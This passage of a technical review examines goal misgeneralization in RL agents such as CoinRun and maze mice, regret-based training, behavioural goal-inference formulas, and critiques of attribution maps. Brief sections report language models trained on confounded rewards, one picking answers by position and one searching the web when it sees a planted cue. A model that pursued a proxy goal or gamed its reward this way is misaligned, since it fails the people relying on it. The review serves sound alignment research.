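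The method predicted the preferred object correctly in 87.71% of clear cases when reaching neither object counted as a possible outcome. When Brown and Young removed that outcome and compared only the two objects, accuracy was 79.03%, which is a better guide to how well the method predicts an agent's choice between them. On this measure, a version that used only the last training stage scored 71.69%, and one that used both stages but ignored their order scored 78.58%. Accounting for order therefore added little overall, though it mattered in particular cases.

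Brown and Young measured those accuracies on the same agents they used to fit the method. When they held out a quarter of the training histories, the average prediction error, measured as a KL divergence, rose only from 0.151 to 0.153. Assigning equal chances to every outcome gave an error of 0.368. The method also worked fairly well when they fitted it to agents with one stage of training and applied it to agents with two.

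This sets a useful standard for interpretability methods. Latent policy gradients predict most of a trained network's preferences without using its internals. A method that does use the internals and gets 79% of these pairs right may therefore provide no information beyond what was already available from the training history. It would be more impressive if the method could identify the agents whose preferences are predicted incorrectly from that history.

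Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, so their data can't show how many such agents there are. Some of the wrong predictions may come from flaws in the method, and others from seed effects like those in the simplified Maze II. Repeating each training history with, say, 20 seeds would separate the two.

### Getting different goals from the same levels

Changing the random seed changes an agent's goal unpredictably, so a researcher who wants agents with known, different goals needs more control. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied both the share of distinguishing levels and the way training selects levels.

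Their alternative to ordinary training uses **regret**, the best average reward possible in a level minus the agent's average reward there. A mouse that always goes to the corner has zero regret when the cheese is there. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse may get nothing, which puts its regret close to the maximum. Ordinary training draws levels at fixed rates, so rare ones have little influence. Regret-based training adds a second program, the adversary, which finds levels with high regret and trains the agent on them. Once the mouse starts ignoring cheese, the adversary gives it more levels where the cheese is outside the corner.

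In theory, the aim is to minimize the worst regret that any mix of levels could produce. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of this minimum also gets within ε of the best possible average reward in any later mix of the same levels. The agent therefore can't be pursuing a proxy goal that loses much more than ε in reward, however rare the levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal were in the original mix. The proof assumes that the adversary can choose those levels and that the reward is correct in them.

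In practice, an adversary first has to find high-regret levels. The simpler method tested, a form of prioritized level replay, saves high-regret levels from the ordinary generator and reuses them. ACCEL, a more advanced method, also makes altered copies, for example by moving a wall. In the maze with cheese in the corner, ordinary training still produced the wrong goal when 1% of levels distinguished it from the intended one, while every regret-based method avoided it.

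The results depend on how well the adversary can estimate regret. When a program calculated the best possible reward exactly, ACCEL largely prevented agents from learning the wrong goal in all three games, even when only 0.001% of levels were distinguishing. It did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests when it instead used the best score the agent had achieved so far. Agents rarely do well by chance in levels with few chests, so their past scores are a poor estimate of the best possible reward.

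The network's input and the length of training also affected the goal. In the game with cheese and a dish, ordinary training was much less likely to produce dish-seekers when the network received one copy of the dish's position instead of six. Longer training helped a little. When 0.1% of levels distinguished the goals, ordinary training gradually stopped producing the wrong goal after 200 million steps. With even fewer such levels, it still did worse than most regret-based methods after 1.5 billion steps.

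A researcher can therefore keep the game, the network design and the level generator fixed and still get a corner-seeking mouse from one training method and a cheese-seeking mouse from another. This is a practical way to build the balanced set of agents needed for a fair test. However, the cheese-seeker has also had far more practice with cheese in unusual places, and an interpretability method might detect that experience instead of the goal. Using several training methods for each goal would reduce this problem.

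Abdel Sadek and colleagues mostly report averages over several seeds, which can't be used to label individual agents. An average near the middle could mean that half the mice always fetch the cheese or that every mouse fetches it half the time.

Even a single training run can pass through several goals. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained a mouse to reach cheese that was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random spot in the rest. At first the mouse moved up and left with equal probability. It then headed reliably for the top-left region, taking the cheese on the way if it could, and only later went straight to the cheese. Not every run showed all the phases.

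The cheese was usually away from the corner, so a shortage of levels that distinguish the goals can't explain the middle phase. Elliott and colleagues argue that training tends to move from simple policies with high regret to more complex ones with low regret, and their measure of complexity rose sharply as regret fell. Saved copies from such a run are an easy source of agents with different goals for building tests, as long as each copy gets its own label.

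### A planted reason for using a tool

Researchers have also trained language models on confounded goals. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained on multiple-choice questions where the right answer is always option A. The model learns to choose answers by their position.

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, to answer questions with the help of web search and Python code. The training set had 500 factual questions, which benefit from a web search, and 500 maths questions, which benefit from code. The reward depended only on the final answer. In each main run, they added one cue to every question of one kind. For the factual questions, one such cue was a source label that looked like an entry in a web index. The model could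 then earn much the same training reward whether it learned to search when a question needed facts or when it saw the label.

They tested the model on maths questions with and without the cue. The table shows the percentage of searches. The maths should not have required any searches.

| Cue planted in factual questions | DeepMath, without and with the cue | GSM8K (school maths), without and with the cue |
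|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 2.7 and 22.6 | 0.9 and 40.1 |
| Instruction to put the answer in tags | 1.7 and 23.4 | 0.0 and 9.5 |
| "Reference" tag | 1.8 and 9.5 | 1.2 and 21.3 |

The largest increase was 39.2 percentage points. Models trained on the same questions without a cue searched at most 1.8 points more when the cue appeared in the test, so the cue's wording alone doesn't explain the effect.

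Planting cues that suggested programming into the maths questions had almost no comparable effect on the use of Python. Yang and colleagues think this is because the model never learned the maths task well. Its accuracy on new factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its maths accuracy stayed at 45–50%. The meaning of the cue also mattered. When they planted the programming cues in the factual questions instead, searches on maths questions rose by at most 3.5 points.

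The strength of the link between cue and task mattered too. With the answer-tag cue, the increase on DeepMath was 21.7 points when every cued training question was factual, 11.7 when 80% were, and zero when 70% were. Yang and colleagues suggest a threshold, but they used one random seed per run. The maze results are a good reason to repeat those runs before relying on an exact threshold.

They also removed the habit by subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary. The cue's effect then fell to 0.3 points or less.

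This experiment tests the model's reason for choosing a tool, not a lasting goal. The CoinRun agent missed its reward by running past the coin, whereas this model could make a pointless search, ignore the result and still answer correctly. With the web-index label, it got 83.0% of the school maths questions right when the cue was present and 84.4% when it was absent. Researchers could fairly use the experiment to test whether an interpretability method identifies the cue as the trigger for the extra searches, but that finding would not show what the model was trying to achieve.

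## Inferring a goal from behaviour with a formula

Most of the labels described so far came from researchers who watched an agent or counted which object it reached first. A formula can assign labels more systematically. It takes an agent's trajectory (the record of its moves) and returns a goal, or a score for how well a given goal explains the moves, without using the network's internals.

### Agents and devices

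In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two ways of explaining behaviour. Physics is the easiest way to predict a falling stone, but a go program is easier to predict by assuming that it is trying to win. Orseau and colleagues call a system a device when they describe it by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent when they describe it by something it maximizes. Any system fits both descriptions to some degree, so they ask which one makes the observed behaviour more probable.

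Langosco and colleagues built their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on this idea. Write τ for a trajectory, R for a reward function the agent might be pursuing, and d for a device. The two explanations give the trajectory these probabilities:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

The prior η is how plausible each reward function or device was before anyone saw the moves. Each sum is called a mixture because it averages over many candidates. By the definition, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the test environment and p_agt exceeds p_dev on average there. The second condition excludes agents that earned low reward only because they got lost.

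A further formula gives the probability of each goal after seeing the moves, known as the posterior:

η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) · η(R)

To use the formula, researchers must decide how an agent with a given goal would move. In the gridworld version, the agent picks a best move with probability 1−ε and some other move with probability ε, and the formula averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. Suppose a mouse takes 20 steps, choosing from four directions each time, and every step is the only best move towards a certain square. Random movement would produce that path with a probability of about 1 in a trillion. An agent heading for that square would produce it with a probability of 1 in 21, after averaging over ε. If 100 squares were equally plausible goals, averaging over them would still give the path a probability of at least 1 in 2,100.

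The devices are much more limited. Each one chooses its move based on the kind of square directly ahead, so it can follow a wall but can't plan a route. The agent explanation can also fit fairly inefficient behaviour. In one example by Orseau and colleagues, a triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, and the formula still classed it as an agent.

### The test in a gridworld

Langosco and colleagues checked their definition on a 20-by-20 grid. They scripted the trajectories instead of training networks, so they knew what each one was meant to represent. The table gives negative natural logarithms of the two probabilities, where a smaller number means a better explanation.

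| Scripted behaviour | −ln p_agt | −ln p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the usual goal square, and the goal is there | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual goal square, but the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second row is the misgeneralizing policy. The agent mixture gives its moves a probability of e^−14.1, about 1 in 1.3 million, and the device mixture gives them e^−30, about 1 in 11 trillion. The method assumes that agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, with a prior of one half each. The probability that this is an agent is therefore

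e^−14.1 / (e^−14.1 + e^−30) = 1 / (1 + e^−15.9) ≈ 0.9999999.

The prior hardly matters here. An observer who initially thought that only one in a thousand such systems was an agent would still end up with a probability of about 0.9999 that this one is.

The result for the incompetent policy is much less secure. The rounded figures 72 and 69 give 0.047, while the published 0.0674 implies a gap of about 2.6 rather than 3, a difference that rounding can explain. A gap of 2.6 makes the device explanation about 14 times as good as the agent explanation. An observer who began 95% sure that this was an agent would still think it slightly more likely than not.

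The misgeneralizing policy and the one that always finds the goal both score 0.9999, and only the reward they collect distinguishes them. The table therefore tests whether the formula can detect that a policy is pursuing some goal. Testing whether the formula identifies the right goal would require the posterior over goals, which Langosco and colleagues do not report.

Their set-up allows such a test in principle. The candidate goals are every accessible square, plus "wherever the goal is now". When the goal has moved and the policy still walks to the usual square, its steps are evidence for the fixed square and against the movable goal. But when the goal is always on the usual square, both candidates give every step the same probability, so the posterior can't distinguish them, however many trajectories the observer collects.

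Orseau and colleagues' triangle produced a milder case of this. When the triangle entered a corridor, the formula had ruled out one balloon as its target but could not distinguish among the others, because the same corridor led to all of them.

Langosco and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to choose a useful prior over goals and that the method's calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) point out that the original method was tested only in small gridworlds, and they test a related method in more complex environments.

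### Scoring one goal at a time

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure of how well a given goal predicts a policy's choices. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right with equal probability and moves towards it 80% of the time. The utility is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

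For each average utility that a mouse could achieve, the method takes the most random policy that achieves it. Any more regular policy would build in assumptions that the goal does not justify. In this example, these policies choose a move with probability

e^(β·U(move)) / (e^(β·U(left)) + e^(β·U(right))),

where U is the utility of the move and β sets how strongly utility affects the choice. The method then finds the β that best predicts the real mouse. Here it is ln 2, which gives the move towards the cheese a probability of 0.8. The score is the average log probability of the mouse's moves under this prediction, minus the same figure for a random guess:

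(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two moves.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. The set of policies covers every achievable utility, including those worse than chance, so β can be negative. The cheese's location predicts the moves of a mouse that avoids it just as well as those of a mouse that seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues say the score reflects how unlikely a policy's performance is to be an accident, and always missing the cheese is as unlikely to be an accident as always getting it. They mention an easy fix, making the score negative when the policy does worse than random, but leave it out for simplicity. Without it, the score can't distinguish seeking the coin from avoiding it, so anyone using the score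 to label agents needs the fix.

They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where the agent must cross from one top corner to the other without stepping onto the cliff between them. Wind sometimes pushes the agent a square too far towards the cliff. They computed two scores for each policy, one using the environment's reward and one using the best-fitting utility function found with a small neural network.

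Both scores fell as the policy became more random. At 10% random moves, the actual reward scored 2.4 and the best-fitting function 26.1; at 50%, they scored 0.20 and 2.9. The gap at 10% is striking because that policy mostly followed the best route for the actual reward. A likely reason is that in MEG's model of behaviour, mistakes that lose more reward are rarer, whereas these policies were as likely to make a random move beside the cliff as anywhere else.

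Another experiment tested policies that were optimal for the reward as the goal was widened from one square to four. The score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 18.9 with four, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The best-fitting function still scored 35.4 with four squares. The policy always went to the nearest part of the goal, so a narrower goal predicted its moves better than the reward it was optimal for. A method that reported the highest-scoring goal would have got this agent's goal wrong, even though its policy was optimal.

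*The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly warns that such a measure shows that behaviour is consistent with maximizing some objective, but does not show that any particular objective is the agent's.

Confounded levels make this worse. Suppose a mouse always goes right. If the cheese is always on the right, "get the cheese" and "go right" both score 0.69. If the cheese is equally often on the left and the right, the score for "get the cheese" drops to 0 while the score for "go right" stays at 0.69, even though the mouse has not changed. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the situations it covers, and suggest that deliberately changing those situations might separate true goals from spurious ones.

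### Why confounded levels cannot settle the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward function. Amin and Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates two reasons why the answer is not unique. One is representational. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each square's reward, never changes what an optimal agent does, so the difference can safely be ignored. A constant reward also fits any behaviour, since every policy is equally good under it.

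The other reason, experimental unidentifiability, is the relevant one here. Two reward functions may lead to different behaviour in some environments, but not in those the observer has seen. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x gives a reward, or perhaps square y gives a smaller one and the agent passes through y whenever doing so doesn't lengthen the trip. An observer can distinguish these explanations only by watching the agent in mazes with different walls.

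Applied to confounded levels, the argument goes as follows:

1. In every confounded level, the intended goal and the proxy goal have exactly the same best policies.
2. The agent plays a best policy for one of these goals.
3. That policy is also a best policy for the other goal, so an agent with the other goal could have made the same moves.
4. A method that receives only the moves must give the same answer for both agents, so it is wrong about at least one.

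Friedl and colleagues call the first condition goal-environment ambiguity, and they use the same reasoning to prove the lemma about training described earlier. An agent could follow an optimal policy for the proxy goal in every possible environment. In the training environments, its policies are also optimal for the intended goal, so a training method that may return any fully capable agent may return this one. The agent would then competently pursue the wrong goal in any environment where the two goals diverge badly.

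Each assumption can fail. One is that the two goals have exactly the same best policies, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues required only that every best policy for the proxy also be best for the intended goal. Under this weaker condition, an agent could play a policy that is best for the coin but not for the right-hand end, which would be evidence about its goal.

Real agents also make mistakes, which might help an observer infer their goals. For example, an agent seeking the coin might hesitate when a crate hides it, while an agent heading for the wall might not. But the observer would have to know which mistakes go with which goal, and the obvious way to learn that is to study agents whose goals are already known from their behaviour on levels that distinguish the two goals.

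A prior that favours simple goals can also choose between goals that fit the behaviour equally well, but it chooses the same goal for every agent that made those moves, so it would give the wrong goal for the agent that had learned to seek the coin.

Observing the agent in more environments can resolve this ambiguity. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely set the rules of movement can recover the reward for every square to any desired precision, apart from the representational differences, unless the reward is the same everywhere. The experimenter first offers choices between pairs of squares, keeping the preferred square each time until only the best remains, and finds the worst square in the same way. For each other square, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst. Adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent gives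 the square's value. Many squares can be tested at once, so a 100-square world needs about 21 experiments for a precision of 1%.

Changing only the walls of a maze is more realistic. On a 10-by-10 grid with rewards from 0 to 10, Amin and Singh's best reward estimates from a single maze were still off by more than 5 for at least one square. Moving the coin in CoinRun is the same kind of experiment.

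Their proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally for one fixed reward in every environment. That is a strong assumption for a trained network, and some of the mice described earlier went for the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an observer who knows an agent's goal and has seen it perform perfectly in training may still be unable to predict what it does next, because that also depends on what the agent expects.

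One example is a medical AI that knows exactly how well two treatments work on its usual patients, whose blood pressure varies. The new patients take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two different models of how blood pressure affects the disease fit all the earlier data. Under one model, the first treatment succeeds in 20% of the new patients and the second in 80%. Under the other, the rates are 80% and 40%. The AI's choice depends on which model it has learned, and an observer cannot tell which from its past behaviour. An observer can rule out more choices when the new situation was already common in training.

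The same problem affects levels that distinguish between the possible goals. A mouse that turns away from the cheese may prefer the corner, or it may have misjudged where a path leads. A single wrong turn is therefore weak evidence of a wrong goal. A mistake becomes a less plausible explanation if the mouse turns away from the cheese in several levels with different layouts.

### Whether access to the network helps

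The fourth step of the argument assumes that the method receives only the agent's moves. Two agents that behave identically in every confounded level but differently once the coin moves must differ somewhere in their weights, so the conclusion does not apply to a method that reads the weights. Friedl and colleagues limit their main impossibility result to training based on behaviour, and suggest feedback from interpretability methods as future work. MacDermott and colleagues think that reverse-engineering a network could reveal its goals in a way that remains accurate in new situations, but they consider the field too young to rely on.

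*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies this approach to a language model navigating a grid. The researchers argue that behaviour alone is insufficient, because an agent can miss its target while acting sensibly on a mistaken picture of the grid. They trained probes, small classifiers that reconstruct this picture from the model's internal activity, and then judged the model's moves against it. This method addresses the problem of mistaken expectations more directly than the problem of coinciding goals.

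Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) are more sceptical in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and then trained probes to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned, but the probes failed. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, and that so many different sets of weights can serve the same goal that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable.

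The experiment does not support such a broad conclusion. It is better evidence that raw weights are hard to read than that they contain no information about what a network has learned. Running each network on examples from both tasks should usually reveal which one it had learned, so the weights did contain the information, even though the probes could not extract it. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the probes' own learning biases might explain the failure, but think this unlikely because linear and non-linear probes gave the same result. The networks were also classifiers, which do not navigate or choose between objects.

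The objection also has a philosophical version. On Dennett's view, as Xu and Rivera describe it, whether a system has goals depends on how well a description in terms of goals models it, not on any observer-independent fact. Their own measure relies on this view even though it examines a policy's internals. If Dennett is right, even complete knowledge of the network would leave the choice of goal partly to the observer. This matters less for testing interpretability methods, because a claim that an agent pursues the coin still predicts where it will go when the coin moves.

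## Attribution maps and the coin in CoinRun

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues described a CoinRun network they had trained for about 2 billion time steps. They found that part of it responded to coins and that a visible coin usually raised the critic's estimate of success. In 2021, jbkjr and Langosco found that the same network runs past a coin that is away from the end of the level, although a reader of the earlier results could easily have concluded that the agent was pursuing coins.

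Researchers can rarely check a published interpretation of a network this way. Either the description of the network was wrong, or it was right but did not support the conclusion about the goal.

### How the maps were made

The main tool was attribution, which calculates how much each part of an input or hidden layer contributed to an output. Hilton and colleagues mostly used it to calculate how much each part of the third of the network's five convolutional layers contributed to the critic's output, because features in the other layers were much harder to interpret.

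The simplest kind of attribution multiplies each number in the layer by the output's sensitivity to that number. The result can be badly wrong. Suppose the critic's estimate rises by 3 points as a coin detector goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat above 1. If the detector is at 2, a small change in it doesn't affect the estimate, so this method gives the coin no credit for the 3-point rise.

Hilton and colleagues used integrated gradients, which averages the sensitivity over the whole way up from zero. Write a for the layer's numbers and F for the part of the network that turns them into the critic's estimate. The attribution to the number a_i is

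a_i × (average of ∂F/∂a_i at the point α·a, as α goes from 0 to 1).

In the example, the sensitivity is 3 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 1.5 and the attribution is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The attributions for a frame add up to F(a) − F(0), the difference between the critic's estimate for that frame and its estimate when the whole layer is set to zero. Hilton and colleagues called positive attribution "good news" and negative attribution "bad news".

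The layer has 32 channels, too many to follow through a video of the game. To reduce the number, Hilton and colleagues calculated attributions for a few thousand frames and applied non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers as the product of two smaller ones with no negative entries. Each row of the large table was a position in a frame, and each column was a channel. One of the smaller tables gave a handful of channel combinations, and the other gave the strength of each combination at each position. Most of the combinations were close to single channels.

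The researchers then named each combination, or feature, by looking at the patches of the game where it responded most strongly. If the patches all contained coins, they called it a coin feature.

This last step is the least reliable, because the strongest examples don't show everything a feature responds to. Hilton and colleagues also found the strongest example for each position on the screen, and saw that the coin feature responded to a white square in the top-left corner. Their version of the game shows the agent's speed there, and white means it is moving right at full speed. They regarded such cases as one feature detecting unrelated things in different places. But the critic estimates how soon the level will end, and a coin and a fast run to the right both suggest that it will end soon, which might be why they shared a feature.

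### Evidence that the features were real

Hilton and colleagues searched for moments when the critic's estimate was badly off. In one case, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin feature. This is decent evidence that the feature affected the critic, but it isn't evidence about the policy, because the mistake was too brief to affect what the agent did.

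Judging by the size of the jump, the false coin may simply have signaled to the critic that the end of the level was closer. With a discount of 0.999 per step and no danger ahead, an estimate of 95% corresponds to a coin about 51 steps away, and 98% to one about 20 steps away.

The stronger evidence came from editing the network. To blind it to a feature, Hilton and colleagues changed the weights of the next layer so that it ignored that feature's combination of channels. If v is the combination, the next layer in effect received

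a − v(v·a)/(v·v)

at each position instead of a. They made one network blind to buzzsaws and another blind to enemies moving left, then tested each on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent failed, by cause.

| Network and game | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
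| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The edits were specific. Blinding the network to buzzsaws made it die on them more often and had no measurable effect on how it dealt with enemies. (Enemies can turn round, which probably explains the smaller rise in the fourth column for the other edit.) But the blindness was only partial. The edit caused about 39% as many extra buzzsaw failures as making the buzzsaws invisible, and repeated edits never got much past 50% without damaging other abilities. The network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

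These results concern the policy as well as the critic, since the policy steers the agent into a saw. Hilton and colleagues had found the features through the critic, and two of them turned out to guide the agent's actions. The coin feature may guide them too, but Hilton and colleagues edited only the two hazard features, and nobody seems to have published a matching edit for coins.

### Why many levels may not be enough

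Hilton and colleagues found mostly clear features only in networks trained on many levels. They varied the number of training levels and trained two networks at each setting. Two researchers then judged how many of each network's eight features made sense. On average, the judges accepted 20% of the features with 100 training levels, 14% with 1,000, 68% with 10,000 and 84% with 100,000.

This led them to propose the diversity hypothesis, which holds that a network will usually develop understandable features for those aspects of a game that vary enough in training, and only for those. CoinRun varies the arrangement of its objects, so the network learns features for them. When the network was trained on only 100 levels, the critic's estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorized how much time was left, and the network's features often focused on irrelevant background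 objects.

The ratings were subjective, the raters could partly guess how many levels a network had been trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend looked clear. Hilton and colleagues considered the hypothesis "highly unproven". If it is right, there is no reason to expect a network to develop a feature that detects coins independently of the end of the level, however many levels it trains on, because the coin is always at the end of a training level.

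Researchers still make attribution maps for agents with far less varied training. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied two other attribution methods to five CoinRun agents, each trained on only 10 levels. Such agents could have memorized their levels, so inferring a goal from their maps would be risky.

### The same network with the coin moved

After seeing the published network run past the coin, jbkjr and Langosco wanted to know whether the coin still raised the critic's value estimate but didn't affect the policy, or whether it affected neither. They ran Hilton and colleagues' tools on levels with randomly placed coins. In most frames, the coin no longer received positive attribution.

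They also repeated the factorization on frames from these levels. In the original analysis, one feature had clearly represented coins. Now several features had coins among their strongest examples, some mixed with buzzsaws and others with coloured ground. The network's response to coins apparently depended on their surroundings, but jbkjr and Langosco called the results "somewhat inconclusive".

They got a clearer answer from a simpler measurement, a plot of the critic's estimate over one whole episode. The estimate may have reacted a little to the coin, but it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall. They concluded that both the critic and the policy had come to favour the proxy. One episode is limited evidence, and the commenter adamShimi asked whether they had tried others.

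In the comments on the post, Hilton agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he had several doubts about the new maps.

His first point was that the network came from the original version of CoinRun, whereas jbkjr and Langosco had built their test from the later Procgen version, which doesn't paint squares in the corner to show the agent's speed. Every test frame therefore lacked squares that the network had always seen in training. The coin feature was known to respond to one of them, so some of the change in the maps may have had nothing to do with where the coin was.

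Hilton also pointed out that they had used the new levels both to choose the features and to calculate the attributions. The old coin feature could still have been contributing, but too little for the factorization to pick it out. They could have tested this by choosing the features on ordinary levels and then calculating their attributions on the new ones.

It was also unclear what a drop in attribution meant. In the earlier example, a coin detector response of 2 times an average sensitivity of 1.5 gave an attribution of 3. The attribution falls to zero if the detector stops responding or if the critic's value estimate stops rising with the detector's response. Hilton thought the real cause was probably a mixture of the two.

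The difference matters for identifying the agent's goal. If the detector fails whenever a coin is away from the wall, the agent might run past coins because it doesn't recognize them. An agent that seeks coins but recognizes them only at the end of a level would behave much like one that just runs to the end. Checking whether the coin feature responds to moved coins would help to tell the two apart.

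Hilton also warned against reading too much into the mixed features, because a feature that gives coins only a small weight can still have coins in nearly all of its strongest examples. In his own article, for example, every example shown for one feature contained a buzzsaw, although the feature often responded to platforms with no buzzsaw nearby.

adamShimi made a more basic objection, that an analysis of different levels can't invalidate features found in the original ones. This seems right. An attribution describes how the network arrived at its output for a particular picture. The coin can contribute to the critic's estimate when it is beside the end wall and contribute nothing elsewhere, and both maps would then be accurate.

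### The critic's wall

The published version looked more closely at the critic. Langosco and colleagues used their own agents this time, so their results do not directly settle what happened in Hilton's network. They compared the critic's estimates with and without the coin (n = 950), drew new attribution maps, and tested what the agent did when it could pass through the end wall.

Langosco and colleagues made their maps with a cruder method than integrated gradients. For each pixel, they took the critic's sensitivity to that pixel, averaged it over the three colours, divided it by the largest value in the frame and blurred the result. The end wall received a large attribution in both training and test levels, while the coin, enemies and buzzsaws received one only occasionally. As in Hilton's maps, the signs were hard to interpret, with some buzzsaws apparently raising the critic's value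 estimate, so they considered only the sizes. They concluded that the wall appeared to matter more than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat.

The agent ran straight through the permeable wall in all 114 trials. If its goal had been to get to the wall, it should have stopped there or at least hesitated. Langosco and colleagues concluded that the actor and the critic had learned different proxies, with the critic valuing the wall and the actor simply moving right.

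So even a perfect attribution map of this critic would have given the wrong goal for the agent. "Wall" is a better answer than "coin" because it predicts that the agent will run past a moved coin, but it fails when the wall is no longer the end of the level.

### How an actor and its critic can disagree

A critic and an actor need different information. On flat ground with no hazards, the critic's correct estimate is about 9.05 points if the coin is 100 steps away and about 9.90 if it is 10 steps away. A critic that can't tell these situations apart will make errors, and training will push it to use whatever reveals the difference, such as the coin or the wall. The actor should press right in both cases, so it can ignore the coin and the wall without doing worse.

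The critic can still train the actor to move right. Suppose its estimate jumps when the wall comes into view. PPO treats the action just before the jump as better than expected and makes it more likely in similar situations. That action is nearly always a move to the right, so the actor gets better at moving right without having to learn anything about walls.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) tested how far the needs of the actor and critic diverge. In one example, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line. Its actor could compress every picture into one of two states, "accept" or "reject", and still act perfectly, but a critic with only those two states could not estimate future reward.

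They also trained PPO agents on Procgen games with separate layers for the actor and critic, and measured what each set of layers encoded. Compared with shared layers, the actor's features contained 23% more information about which action the agent had just taken, and the critic's contained 48% less. Information about which training level the agent was in fell by 20% in the actor and rose by 35% in the critic. Information about the value of the situation rose in both, by 37% in the actor and 41% in the critic, so the split was not complete.

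Since the actor and critic share convolutional layers in the CoinRun agents, a coin feature could be there entirely for the critic's benefit.

Calculating attributions to the policy's output instead would remove one source of error, but not all of them. Hilton and colleagues' method works for any output, and their interface covered the policy too, although their article concentrated on the critic. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* that explanations designed to match an agent's actions can also highlight the wrong things, because different actions may earn the same reward and the same actions may earn different rewards. They prefer to look for features that preserve the reward. That is unlikely to help in confounded levels, since an agent guided only by the wall would earn the same reward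 as one guided by the coin.

Another approach measures how the agent's actual reward changes when it can't see something. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) separates explaining an agent's behaviour from explaining its expected return. It explains expected return by calculating how much reward the agent would get if it could see only some of the features. The invisible-coin test by Shah and colleagues was a simple version of this. Seeing the coin contributed almost nothing to their agent's reward, regardless of how it might have affected a critic's value estimate.

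### Checking other maps by changing the game

People have also read too much into saliency maps in games other than CoinRun. Many researchers use these heat maps to show which parts of the picture affected an output. *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of a piece of food with a high attribution score, from which people may infer that the agent is about to eat it.

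*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed how often researchers check such readings. In 11 papers, it found 46 claims about agents, all based on saliency maps. Forty of them offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, not just a description of what it focused on. Only three came with any further experimental evidence.

They recommend stating each claim in a falsifiable form: a certain object is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. They then recommend testing the claim by changing the game itself. This is better than blurring or masking pixels, as many saliency methods do, because it produces images that could really occur.

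Atrey and colleagues tried this on a well-known claim about Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Trained agents often open a tunnel through the bricks and send the ball up it, and the tunnel can be bright on a saliency map, as if the agent were aiming at it. When they moved the tunnel sideways or mirrored the whole scene, the bright patch didn't follow the tunnel reliably, so the saliency depended at least partly on where the tunnel was.

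This counts against the map more than against the claim that the agent aims at a tunnel. Atrey and colleagues measured where the bright patch went, and an agent could keep aiming at a tunnel after the map changed. The CoinRun tests are stronger in this respect because they also recorded where the agent went.

Another of their tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, where the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. They froze the score, reset it from time to time, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down. The agent played worse, to different degrees, so the score did matter, as the map had indicated. But the saliency of the score hardly changed, and it correlated only weakly with the loss of reward (between 0.04 and 0.27), so the map didn't show how the agent was using the score.

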